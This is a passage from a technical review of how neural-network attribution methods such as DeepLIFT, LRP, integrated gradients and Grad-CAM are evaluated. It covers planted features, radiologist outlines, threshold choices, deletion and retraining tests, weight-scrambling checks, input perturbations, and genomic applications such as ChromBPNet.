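The misses probably have the same cause as the uneven scores for the minimum of two numbers. The output of a network that must detect both motifs is limited by the weaker signal, much as a minimum is limited by the smaller number. RevealCancel corrected the scores in both cases. In the DNA network, it was needed only in the fully connected layer, which combines the evidence for the two motifs. Using Rescale in the convolutional layers reduced noise from motif detectors that had not fired.

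The RevealCancel scores also depended on how many copies of a motif a sequence contained. Multiple TAL1 motifs in a sequence shared the score for TAL1's presence. A fixed cut-off that selects a motif when it occurs once can therefore miss the same motif in a sequence with three copies, even though the network detects it in both sequences.

This is good evidence for the mixed rule on this kind of task, but the test was small and favourable. The network had only two convolutional layers, the background was random, and DeepLIFT's developers designed the simulation. They also checked whether motif matches scored above zero, which is easier than selecting the right letters with a threshold.

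### Shapes planted in images

Tjoa and Guan (2020), in *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, built a similar test for images. Their program draws simple cells on three kinds of background, in ten classes. Some classes differ in the colour of the cell's border, some in a bar or plus sign inside it, and some in the number of tails. One class contains no cell. For every image, the program also draws a mask that separates the distinguishing feature from the rest of the cell.

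They fine-tuned three standard image networks, which classified 95% to 99% of new images correctly, and compared eight scoring methods, including DeepLIFT and its averaged version, DeepSHAP. They used Captum for these two methods, so those results apply to the Rescale rule. They divided each map by its largest absolute score and sorted the pixels using two cut-offs. Pixels above the higher cut-off counted as the distinguishing feature, and those between the two counted as the rest of the cell. They lowered the cut-offs together in small steps, from 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.225 and 0.025.

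Most methods had low recall, meaning they found only a small share of the masked pixels. The maps tended to be grainy and to mark only the edges of the cells. The plain gradient had the highest average recall, on the network AlexNet, but also marked a halo of pixels around the cell. DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP gave negative scores to some distinguishing features, and Tjoa and Guan judged from the maps that using absolute values would greatly improve recall. DeepLIFT's maps could also differ in quality between two correctly classified cells of the same class.

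Part of the low recall comes from the mask, which marks every pixel of the cell's border and inside as important and gives the border the higher score. A planted feature is certain to be in the image, but the network may use only part of it. It can recognise a red border from a small piece, and if the border identifies the class, it does not need the inside at all. An incomplete map may therefore describe the network correctly.

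When a network mistook a cell with a plus sign for a cell with one tail, DeepLIFT highlighted a part of the shape that looked like a tail. A user would want this kind of explanation for a mistake, but DeepLIFT did not give one for some similar mistakes.

### Radiologists' outlines

The most thorough comparison of DeepLIFT and LRP with experts uses chest X-rays. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) tested seven scoring methods on networks trained with CheXpert, a large public collection. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, such as fluid around the lungs or an enlarged heart. A separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings, which showed how closely experts agree with one another.

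To turn a map into a region, Saporta and colleagues used Otsu's method, which chooses the cut-off that best separates the scores into a high and a low group. It does this by maximising

$$w_1 w_2\,(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2 ,$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the shares of pixels in the two groups and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are their mean scores. On the twelve-score track used earlier to compare thresholds, it selects positions 4–6. Saporta and colleagues set a separate cut-off for each kind of finding. They also tried the cut-off that gave the best average IoU on a separate set of validation images, and the results were similar.

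All seven methods agreed with the outlines significantly less well than the second group of radiologists did. Grad-CAM generally localised best of the seven, even though its maps are coarser than those from DeepLIFT and LRP. Saporta and colleagues ran DeepLIFT and LRP on only one type of network, DenseNet121, but tested Grad-CAM on three.

The detailed comparison with the radiologists covers only Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM's average IoU was about a quarter lower than the radiologists', and about three quarters lower for lung lesions. The gap was largest for findings that were small or had complex shapes. But Grad-CAM did better than the radiologists on two of the ten findings, collapsed lung tissue and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material).

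Saporta and colleagues also measured the hit rate, which requires only that the highest-scoring pixel lie inside the outline. The two measures can disagree. In one X-ray with fluid around the lungs, the selected region had an IoU of 0.078, but its highest-scoring pixel lay inside the outline. The hit rate is enough for someone who wants to know where to look first, but seeing the extent of a finding requires a high IoU.

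Grad-CAM sometimes agreed poorly with the outlines even when the network's predictions were accurate. The network recognised support devices such as tubes with an AUROC of 0.969, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but Grad-CAM's average IoU for them was 0.163 and its hit rate was 0.357. Saporta and colleagues point out that either the network or the scoring method could cause such a gap. The network may recognise a tube from one short section, or from other features of patients who have tubes.

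### When a network looks elsewhere

Nam and Lee (2021), in *Improving Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks in Medical Diagnosis*, describe a case in which the network itself may be the reason that relevance falls outside the marked region. They trained three networks to distinguish pneumonia from normal chest X-rays, with AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.86. On X-rays with pneumonia, the relevance was scattered outside the boxes that marked the disease. On normal X-rays, it followed the clear shape of the lungs. Nam and Lee concluded that the networks had learned what healthy lungs look like and treated anything else as pneumonia.

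Nam and Lee also examined CheXNet, an existing network trained to recognise 14 conditions. Its AUROC on the same task was slightly lower, at 0.827, but its maps matched the boxes much better. If Nam and Lee are right about their own networks, accurate maps of those networks would fail a test based on boxes. Their evidence is the maps themselves, however, so the scoring method could still be at fault.

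### Lung outlines and LRP rules

A recent comparison of LRP rules uses outlines of the whole lungs instead of the disease. Hathalia, Elegbede and Liu (2026), in *Explainable Deep Learning for COVID-19 and Pneumonia Classification in Chest X-ray Images*, trained small networks on X-rays reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. The networks were about 95% accurate. Hathalia and colleagues drew the lung outlines themselves, rescaled each map from 0 to 1, and calculated the IoU at cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.7. These are the average IoUs for five of the 16 variants:

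| Rule | Pneumonia, 0.5 | Pneumonia, 0.7 | COVID-19 without pneumonia, 0.5 | COVID-19 without pneumonia, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| $z^+$ | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Epsilon | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| $w^2$ | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Flat | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

The pneumonia columns are for the two-class network. The flat rule divides relevance equally among a unit's inputs, regardless of their weights, so it serves as a control.

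The high IoU values are hard to interpret without a baseline. If a thresholded map selects every pixel, its IoU equals the lungs' share of the image, which can be large. The best rule's IoU barely changed between the two cut-offs, which would happen if most pixels passed both. In the three-class task, the same rule produced a visibly weak map in one example, yet no rule had a higher average IoU.

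The conversion to greyscale may be part of the problem. The original maps show positive relevance in red and negative relevance in blue. Such colour scales often show zero as white, which is the brightest value in greyscale. If this one did, the least relevant pixels would have passed the cut-off. This would also explain the flat rule's very low IoU, because its colour covered nearly the whole image. Until someone has checked this possible explanation, the ranking of the rules is weak evidence.

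Hathalia and colleagues do not present the IoU as a measure of how well the maps locate disease. A map that follows the lungs can still miss a small patch of pneumonia, and the IoU will tend to be higher for a disease that affects both lungs than for one confined to a small area.

### How the cut-off changes the ranking

Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, measured how much a comparison depends on the cut-off. Aksoy trained a network to recognise melanoma and compared seven scoring methods with outlines of the skin lesions on 500 images. The methods did not include DeepLIFT or LRP, but four of them were versions of integrated gradients. Aksoy rescaled each map from 0 to 1 and calculated its average IoU at several cut-offs:

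| Method | IoU at 0.3 | IoU at 0.5 | IoU at 0.7 | Area under the IoU curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 | 0.184 |
| Integrated gradients, averaged over noisy copies | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 | 0.117 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.141 |
| Integrated gradients, guided path | 0.151 | 0.079 | 0.041 | 0.097 |
| Integrated gradients, blurred path | 0.143 | 0.079 | 0.047 | 0.098 |
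| Integrated gradients, standard | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.020 | 0.061 |

LIME scores whole segments of an image by hiding them in different combinations and fitting a linear model to the network's outputs. It ranks fourth at a cut-off of 0.3, second at 0.5 and first at 0.7, because its IoU stays the same while that of the other methods falls.

A method's IoU can fall even when every pixel it selects lies inside the lesion. In that case, the IoU equals the share of the lesion that the selected region covers, so it falls whenever a higher cut-off removes pixels. Standard integrated gradients often produces a few very high scores, so a cut-off of 0.7 may leave only a few pixels. This could explain most of its drop in IoU from 0.090 to 0.020.

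Selecting the whole image would give an average IoU of at least 0.08, because the lesion sizes that Aksoy reports imply that the average lesion covers at least 8% of the image. At a cut-off of 0.7, only LIME and XRAI score above 0.08.

Lesion size also affects the ranking. Grad-CAM's area score was 0.046 on roughly the smallest third of lesions and 0.171 on the largest, while the blurred version of integrated gradients scored 0.096 on both. XRAI scored only slightly higher on the small lesions, at 0.106, so its clear lead across the full set depends partly on larger ones.

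Nam and Lee found a similar reversal with LRP. They used the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ on CheXNet and compared it with class activation maps (CAM), a forerunner of Grad-CAM. The test included 984 X-rays with boxes drawn around the disease. For cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, the average IoUs were:

| Cut-off | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 0.336 | 0.439 | 0.525 | 0.591 | 0.635 |
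| LRP | 0.687 | 0.569 | 0.428 | 0.441 | 0.424 |

At a cut-off of 0.1, LRP's IoU was twice CAM's, but at 0.5 CAM's was much higher. A CAM map is broad and smooth, so a higher cut-off removes pixels outside the heart. LRP's map is more detailed, and a higher cut-off leaves scattered pieces of it. For six of the other seven conditions, LRP still had the higher IoU at 0.5, though sometimes only slightly. CAM's IoU was still rising at 0.5 for all eight conditions, and Nam and Lee did not test higher cut-offs.

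Nam and Lee's figures for small lesions may be inflated. LRP reached a mean IoU of 0.551 for lung nodules at a cut-off of 0.5, which is very high for such small targets. In image segmentation, "mean IoU" often averages the object's IoU with the background's. If Nam and Lee calculated it this way, a map that selected nothing would score almost 0.5 on a small nodule.

### Signed or absolute scores

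The treatment of negative scores can matter even more than the cut-off. *Evaluation of importance estimators in deep learning classifiers for Computed Tomography* explains a network that detects whether a patient received a contrast agent before a chest scan. The agent makes blood vessels stand out, so experts know where to look, and a clinical expert helped outline these areas on 290 images. The network was correct 99.4% of the time.

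The table below gives two measures of agreement with the outlines. The first is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is approximately the chance that a random pixel inside the outline scores higher than one outside it. The second is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap of two regions divided by the sum of their areas. The Dice coefficient is usually higher than the IoU. For example, a Dice coefficient of 0.63 corresponds to an IoU of 0.46.

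| Method | AUC, signed | AUC, absolute | Best Dice, signed | Best Dice, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, black reference | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Integrated gradients, black and white references | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Expected gradients | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Gradient | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| SmoothGrad (gradient averaged over noisy copies) | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

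Integrated gradients is barely better than chance with signed scores but close to the best with absolute scores. Many pixels inside the outlines must therefore have strongly negative scores. A user who kept only the highest positive scores would miss these pixels.

An outline marks where the evidence is, but not whether it supports or opposes the prediction, so strong negative scores inside the outline lower the signed AUC even if they are right. In this case they were probably wrong, because a deletion test in the same study suggested that pixels with negative scores supported the correct answer. The CT study suggests that integrated gradients may often get the sign wrong in complex networks. DeepLIFT was not in this comparison, but its negative scores on the distinguishing features of synthetic cells raise the same concern.

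Absolute values are not always better, since they lowered the best Dice coefficient for expected gradients from 0.55 to 0.42. That measure averages scores within image segments, as XRAI does, so positive and negative scores can cancel unless absolute values are used. The choice between signed and absolute scores therefore needs testing together with the rest of the procedure.

### Cut-offs tuned on the answer

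The best Dice coefficients in the CT study use the share of the image that gave the highest average, usually 5% to 10%. A user without outlines could not have known which share to choose. Nguezet, Fute and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning*, went further and tuned the cut-off separately for each test image. They tried cut-offs from the 70th to the 97th percentile on each brain scan and kept the one whose region best matched the true tumour mask. The chosen percentiles ranged from 71 to 96.

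This gives an upper limit on how well a cut-off in that range could do, rather than an estimate of performance on new patients. Even so, the best of the three methods tested, Grad-CAM++, reached an average IoU of only 0.259, while Grad-CAM reached 0.157 and ScoreCAM 0.155. The network also had an advantage, because it had learned to outline tumours through a second output during training.

Nguezet and colleagues recommend their procedure for hospitals that have few labelled masks. But as they describe it, choosing the cut-off for a new scan requires that scan's tumour mask. A fair test would set the cut-off on other images, as Saporta and colleagues did with their validation set.

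### Measures without a single cut-off

Aksoy calculates the IoU at 19 cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.95 and uses the area under the resulting curve, so that a researcher cannot pick the one cut-off that favours a preferred method. XRAI scores highest on this measure, followed by LIME. The cut-offs span only 0.9 of the scale, so the area cannot exceed 0.9, and LIME's constant IoU of 0.157 gives an area of 0.141.

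The area still depends on how the scores are spaced. Suppose positions 4–6 of the twelve-score track are the true region, and a user sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by the maximum. The three positions then score 0.71, 1 and 0.64, and the area under the IoU curve is 0.66. Squaring all the scores changes these three to 0.51, 1 and 0.41. The ranking stays the same, but the area falls to 0.57 because fewer positions pass the higher cut-offs. A method that produces a few extreme scores is at a disadvantage for the same reason.

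The ROC curve avoids this problem because it depends only on the ranking. In this example, the area under the curve (AUC) is 1 both before and after squaring. But a high AUC does not guarantee a useful region when the target is small. The outlines in the CT study cover 3.6% of the image on average. If a cut-off selected 80% of the pixels inside an outline of that size and 10% of those outside, 77% of the selected pixels would lie outside the outline.

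These measures help compare scoring methods, but a user who wants to show a region still has to choose a cut-off. Aksoy's area score favours XRAI over LIME, yet LIME did slightly better at 0.7. If outlined images are available, the user can set a cut-off for each method on some of them and measure the overlap on the rest, along with the overlap from selecting the whole image. Without outlines, the user can at least show the region at several cut-offs, so readers can see how much it changes.

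## Tests that delete regions, scramble the model or alter the input

Most users have no outlines of the regions that matter, so many researchers test scores against the network's behaviour. They delete a high-scoring region and measure how the output changes. They also replace the network's weights with random numbers and check whether the scores change, or alter the input slightly and check whether the scores stay roughly the same.

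### Turning an 8 into a 3

If a selected region mattered to the output, erasing it should change the output more than erasing another region of the same size. Shrikumar and colleagues tested DeepLIFT in this way on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Their network classified 99.2% of the test digits correctly. The aim was to find the pixels whose removal would make a digit of one class, $c_o$, look to the network like a digit of a target class, $c_t$. They ranked each pixel $i$ by the difference between its scores for the two classes:

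$$S_i^{\text{diff}} = S_{i,c_o} - S_{i,c_t}.$$

They erased pixels from the highest difference downward, but only those with a positive difference, and at most 157 of the 784 pixels (20%). They then measured the change in the log-odds of the two classes, which equal the difference between their logits:

$$\log\frac{P_{c_o}}{P_{c_t}} = f_{c_o}(x) - f_{c_t}(x).$$

Over 1,000 images, DeepLIFT with the RevealCancel rule changed the log-odds most. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input, and using 10 integration steps instead of 5 made no difference. Integrated gradients corrects for saturated units and sudden jumps in the gradient, so Shrikumar and colleagues infer that both problems are uncommon on these digits. Guided backpropagation separated the classes poorly, perhaps because it discards negative gradients.

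The test measures the change in log-odds, which can differ from the sum of the erased pixels' scores. In the toy network, with the vertical bar as the original class, the top bar as the target and a black reference, the score differences are 0.6, 2.4 and 0.8 for the pixels of the vertical bar and −1.8 for the stray pixel. When the test erases the vertical bar and leaves the stray pixel, the log-odds fall from 2 to −1, a change of 3, but the scores of the erased pixels add up to 3.8. Summation-to-delta guarantees that the two match only if the test erases every pixel, including the stray one.

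Erasing a pixel sets it to zero, which is also the reference for DeepLIFT and integrated gradients. Gradient times input measures from zero too, so this match cannot explain why RevealCancel beat that method and integrated gradients. But it may have put guided backpropagation at a disadvantage. Methods with a zero reference never select the black background. Guided backpropagation has no reference, so its 157 pixels can include background pixels, and erasing those changes nothing.

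Replacing pixels with black also works better for digits than it would for photographs, since an 8 with part of its stroke missing can look like an ordinary 3. But the test can only erase strokes, so it can't show whether a method finds the gaps that distinguish a 3 from an 8. A zero reference would give those gaps a score of zero in any case.

### Perturbation curves on photographs

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, developed a deletion test for photographs. They divided each image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and ranked the squares by relevance. Starting with the most relevant, they replaced one square after another with random colours and recorded the class score $f$ after each step. Their summary measure is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), the average fall in the score over $L$ steps:

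$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \Big(f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\Big)\right\rangle,$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements and the brackets denote the average over all images.

AOPC is higher when the regions are removed in the right order, as well as when the right regions are selected. Blackening the toy image's bar in the order centre, top, bottom lowers the logit from 4 to 1, then 0, then 0, which gives an AOPC of 2.75. In the reverse order, the logit falls to 3, then 1, then 0, and the AOPC is 2.

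Samek and colleagues tested 5,040 images from each of three datasets, replacing 15.7% of each image over 100 steps. They repeated the random replacement ten times. LRP had the highest AOPC on all three datasets, with the epsilon rule slightly ahead of the alpha-beta rule. Deconvolution, a forerunner of guided backpropagation, came second. Gradient maps did worse than a random order on one dataset, whose images differed from those used to train the network.

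Several of the researchers had also developed LRP, but they replaced deleted regions with random colours, which did not match LRP's built-in reference of zero. A larger limitation is that the gradient maps showed only the size of each derivative, ignoring its sign and not multiplying it by the input. The result therefore shows that contributions predict the effect of deletion better than sensitivities do, but not that LRP beats gradient times input, which for ReLU networks is nearly the same method as LRP's epsilon rule.

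The deletion scores in common use since then follow the same idea. An insertion test instead starts from an uninformative image, such as a blurred copy, and adds features in order of relevance. If the map is good, the class score should rise quickly. Sarpong and Commey point out that the result depends on the starting image.

LRP rules still do well on such tests. In 2026, *Playing the Network Backward* compared many methods by erasing up to 20% of each image in order of relevance. AttnLRP did best on a vision transformer, the epsilon rule on VGG-16 and the gamma rule on ResNet-50.

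### Erased images and retraining

A photograph with regions erased looks unlike anything in the training data, so the class score may fall because the network has lost important information or because the image is unfamiliar. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on normal photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but the same kind of network reached 63.53% when trained on the altered photographs. Most of the information needed for classification was therefore still there, and the first network failed mainly because the images were unfamiliar.

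Their remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute relevance scores for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels in each image with the mean colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images, five for each method and percentage.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. The lower it is, the more information the scores had located.

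Hooker and colleagues first checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information. They used the worst possible ranking, which put the useless features first. Removing features in this order without retraining the model made accuracy fall quickly, so the ranking looked good, but when they retrained the model, accuracy stayed constant until they began removing the four informative features.

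When models were retrained, gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than a random choice of pixels on three large image datasets, although they had appeared to work without retraining. Squaring the scores before ranking them made all three methods slightly better than random. Squaring moves pixels with strongly negative scores to the top of the ranking, so the improvement is consistent with the CT study, in which absolute scores from integrated gradients agreed with experts far better than signed ones. Two other methods did much better than random. One averages squared gradients over noisy copies of the image, and the other takes the variance of the gradients across the copies.

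Hooker and colleagues did not test DeepLIFT or LRP, and they warn against treating their three basic methods as representative of others. The closest result for DeepLIFT comes from *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), which ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images. With DeepSHAP, an averaged version of DeepLIFT, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels had been removed. The same was true of integrated gradients and guided backpropagation.

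This is weaker evidence against DeepSHAP than it looks, because most users want to know which features a particular network uses, and ROAR doesn't test that directly. *GANMEX* (2020), which proposes references for comparing one class with another, notes that ordinary deletion tests a single network, while ROAR tests a series of new ones. ROAR is therefore more a measure of which features are informative in the dataset. Suppose a network recognises a bird only by its beak and the scores correctly mark the beak. A new network trained on images with the beaks removed can learn to use the wings, so its accuracy may not fall at all.

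The shape of the erased area can also reveal the class. If a method marks exactly the strokes of an 8 and the test erases them, the erased area still has the shape of an 8, and a retrained network can learn to recognize it. A precise map may then score worse on this test than a vague one.

Other researchers keep the original network and try to make the altered images more like those it was trained on. Picard and colleagues looked for better replacement values. Sarpong and Commey describe methods that fill the deleted region with plausible content from a generative model, although this second model then needs validating as well.

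### Blurring improves the results

Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that ROAR favours smooth maps. In the paper's 2026 version, they blurred relevance maps before running the test. Blurring uses neither the network nor the image, so it cannot add information about how the network made its decision. They made 81 comparisons of accuracy with and without blurring, covering nine kinds of map, three datasets and three percentages of removed pixels, and repeated them with ROAD, a variant of ROAR designed to reduce such confounding effects.

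| Change to the map | ROAR result improved | ROAD result improved |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 76 of 81 | 78 of 81 |
| Maximum over neighbouring pixels | 74 of 81 | 76 of 81 |

They also proved that a map can get a better ROAR result while containing less information about the network. In their example, an image has two pixels and the label depends only on the first. The original map ranks one pixel or the other higher, depending on the network or the scoring method. A simple transformation makes every map rank the first pixel higher. The transformed maps contain no information about the network, but they get a better score because deleting their top pixel always removes the information needed to predict the label.

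Blurring might also help for a legitimate reason. A noisy map can contain useful information and still rank individual pixels badly, and averaging neighbours reduces the noise. But noise can't explain another of their results, in which they removed either random single pixels or one random rectangle from bird photographs:

| Share of image removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
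| Accuracy, random pixels | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy, one random rectangle | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

Removing half of the image as a rectangle does far more damage than removing 90% of it as scattered pixels, although neither choice uses any information about the network. A single missing pixel is much easier to guess from its surroundings than a missing head. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients tend to produce scattered maps, which puts them at a disadvantage in ROAR however accurate they are. But the random control in Hooker and colleagues' experiments was also scattered, so this bias alone does not explain why integrated gradients did worse than random.

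### Scrambling the weights

A relevance map is supposed to describe what a particular network has learned, so replacing the learned weights with random numbers should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by randomising a network's layers one after another, from the output down to the input, and comparing each new map with the original. In a second test, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

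Gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. The maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed even when every layer was randomized, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

The result for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. The rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers if they used signed scores, but stayed well above zero if they used absolute scores. In the absolute-score maps, a bird in the photograph remained recognisable after they randomised many layers. On digits, the maps from a network trained on shuffled labels still showed the digit clearly enough that an analyst could have mistaken them for real explanations.

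The cause is the multiplication by the input. In the toy image, five pixels are black, and with a black reference they score zero whatever the weights are. Before scrambling, DeepLIFT gives the four white pixels scores of 1.6, 2.4, 0.8 and −0.8. Suppose they score −0.9, 0.4, −1.2 and 0.7 afterward. The rank correlation between the two maps over all nine pixels is then −0.42 with signed scores but 0.84 with absolute ones. Someone who selects a region by absolute value could get the same four pixels from the original and scrambled networks.

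Sarpong and Commey write in their survey that DeepLIFT and the epsilon rule pass the weight-scrambling test, citing Adebayo and colleagues. But Adebayo and colleagues tested neither method and only mention that both approximate gradient times input in ReLU networks. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) did test DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP, and reports that both are sensitive to scrambled weights. It bases this on a visual comparison of the maps, which Adebayo and colleagues had shown to be unreliable, although their warning concerned maps that look unchanged. It is therefore plausible that DeepLIFT passes, but the evidence is weak.

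*Playing the Network Backward* provides better data for LRP. It scrambled three image networks completely and measured how much of each map's structure remained. On the vision transformer, maps from the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the original maps, the highest of all the methods. On VGG-16, the correlation for the epsilon rule was 0.34. The alpha-beta result agrees with Sixt and colleagues' finding that the rule's maps barely depend on a network's last layers.

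The same study also measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how differently two networks distribute relevance among the routes from output to input. After scrambling, this difference was close to its value for fully random networks, even for images whose maps had changed little. So the rule does respond to the weights, but much of the response disappears when the routes are added up at each pixel. This helps explain the failure, which remains a problem because users normally see only the map.

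### Objections to the scrambling test

A method that drew a new random map for every network would pass this test, so the test can reject a method but can't show that its scores are right.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that failing a model randomization test is also hard to interpret, because the result depends on the task and the data. Suppose each image contains a single object on a plain background. The trained network has to use the object, and even a random network responds most strongly where the image isn't plain background. The saliency maps for the two networks can then look alike, so the method fails the test even though both maps are correct.

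The paper therefore used images that contain two objects, such as a digit and a shape. It trained one network to classify the digit and another to classify the shape, so a good map should highlight a different object for each. Maps from both the gradient and guided backpropagation did this, and they also differed visibly from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, therefore passed the new one. The new test measures only whether a map highlights the right object. Someone who wants to know which part of the object mattered would still have reason to worry about a method that behaves like an edge detector.

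### Small changes to the input

The third kind of test keeps the network fixed and changes the image so slightly that a person sees no difference and the predicted class stays the same. If the scores change a lot, a user can't rely on their details.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested how small changes to the input affect the scores from gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule. For each of 512 photographs that a network had classified correctly, they compared each method's 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after the change. Random noise of 8 brightness levels per pixel reduced the average overlap to less than 30% for all three methods. Two random selections of 1,000 pixels from a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels would overlap by about 2%.

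Changes designed to affect the scores disrupted them far more than random changes did. They could move the highlighted area from the main object to the background without changing the predicted class and with little effect on the network's confidence. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disrupt, but its scores could still be changed. Scores for the smaller CIFAR-10 images were less affected, which fits Ghorbani and colleagues' explanation that many tiny changes add up when an input has many pixels.

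Random noise changed the ranking of individual pixels but left the overall shape of the map largely intact. Selecting a fixed number of top pixels therefore gives unstable results even without an attacker. Averaging the scores over larger areas before applying a threshold should help, although Ghorbani and colleagues did not test this. Changes designed by an attacker are a different problem because they can move the whole highlighted area.

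Ghorbani and colleagues do not conclude that the scoring methods are broken. A gradient measures how the network responds near one input. If the network responds differently near an almost identical input, two very different maps can both be right, and the fragility is in the network. This defence is weaker for DeepLIFT because its scores explain the difference between the image and a fixed reference, and neither the image nor the output has changed much. The hidden units may have changed, so DeepLIFT may still describe the network's internal calculation correctly, but a user who wants to know which part of the photograph mattered gets conflicting answers for two nearly identical images.

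### Where the tests disagree

*Playing the Network Backward* reports several kinds of test on the same vision transformer, so it shows directly how their results differ. The table covers 565 photographs, except for the last column, which covers 200. "Relevance on the object" is the share of relevance inside the object's outline. The deletion score is the area under the curve while the test erases the top-ranked 20% of the image. The last column gives the largest change in the map after a small change to the input.

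| Method | Relevance on the object (higher is better) | Deletion score (lower is better) | Instability (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.41 | 8.08 | 1.29 |
| KernelSHAP (estimates Shapley values by masking) | 0.57 | 7.50 | 0.90 |
| LRP, gamma rule | 0.64 | 6.64 | 0.30 |
| AttnLRP | 0.64 | 6.43 | 0.46 |
| LRP, alpha-beta rule | 0.51 | 6.97 | 0.17 |
| Alpha-beta rule, sharpened | 0.71 | 7.48 | 0.73 |

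The last row is the study's own variant, which concentrates relevance on the strongest routes. It puts more relevance on the object than any other method but does worse than the ordinary alpha-beta rule on deletion and stability. The network may also use some of the background, and a map confined to the object would leave those pixels out.

The ordinary alpha-beta rule has the most stable maps in the table, and it also kept the most structure when the weights were scrambled. Both results may occur because its maps mostly copy the outlines of the input. Such maps change little when the input changes slightly or when the network changes. An edge detector would do very well on stability but fail the scrambling test. A random map would pass the scrambling test despite being unstable. Good stability is therefore only reassuring if the same map also responds to the weights.

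Tests of integrated gradients also give conflicting results. It was the most stable of the three methods that Ghorbani and colleagues tested. In Hooker and colleagues' deletion test, it lowered accuracy quickly, but it did worse than random once they retrained the network. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also found that it did poorly in ROAR and remarks that satisfying the axioms had not been enough. ROAR is biased against scattered maps, so these poor results are weaker evidence against integrated gradients than they first appear.

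DeepLIFT is harder to compare across these tests because each used a different version. RevealCancel did best in the digit-erasing test, the Rescale rule was fragile on photographs, and DeepSHAP did badly in ROAR. The digit test also used a small network with black as a natural reference, while the other two used colour images and versions without RevealCancel. A direct comparison would run both rules, with the same references, through all of these tests on one large image network.

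## How the methods are used in genomics, medicine and language models

Papers that apply relevance scores in a particular field show which settings researchers choose, and some also test the scores with laboratory experiments. Genomics has the most of these experiments because biologists can change a few letters of DNA and measure the effect in a cell or an animal.

### From DNA sequence to motifs

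Proteins pack most of a cell's DNA tightly, but the stretches that control genes tend to lie open. Two common experiments, ATAC-seq and DNase-seq, locate open DNA with enzymes that cut wherever they can reach, Tn5 and DNase-I respectively. In *ChromBPNet*, Pampari, Shcherbina and colleagues (2025) trained a convolutional network to predict these cuts from the sequence alone. The network takes 2,114 letters and predicts, for a 1,000-letter stretch, the total number of cuts and a profile that gives the probability of a cut at each position.

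They explain its predictions in four steps:

1. Shuffle the input sequence 20 times, keeping the frequencies of adjacent letter pairs.
2. Compute DeepLIFT scores against each shuffled copy and average them.
3. Give the scores for many sequences to TF-MoDISco, which selects seqlets and groups them into motifs.
4. Compare the motifs with databases of known binding patterns, and with ChIP-seq experiments, which map where a particular protein binds.

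The total count is a single number, so it can serve directly as the target output. The profile has 1,000 outputs. For these, Pampari and colleagues compute the score $C_{ij}$ of each input letter $i$ for each output position $j$, and weight it by the predicted probability $p_j$:

$$C_i = \sum_j p_j\, C_{ij}.$$

Positions where the network expects many cuts therefore count most.

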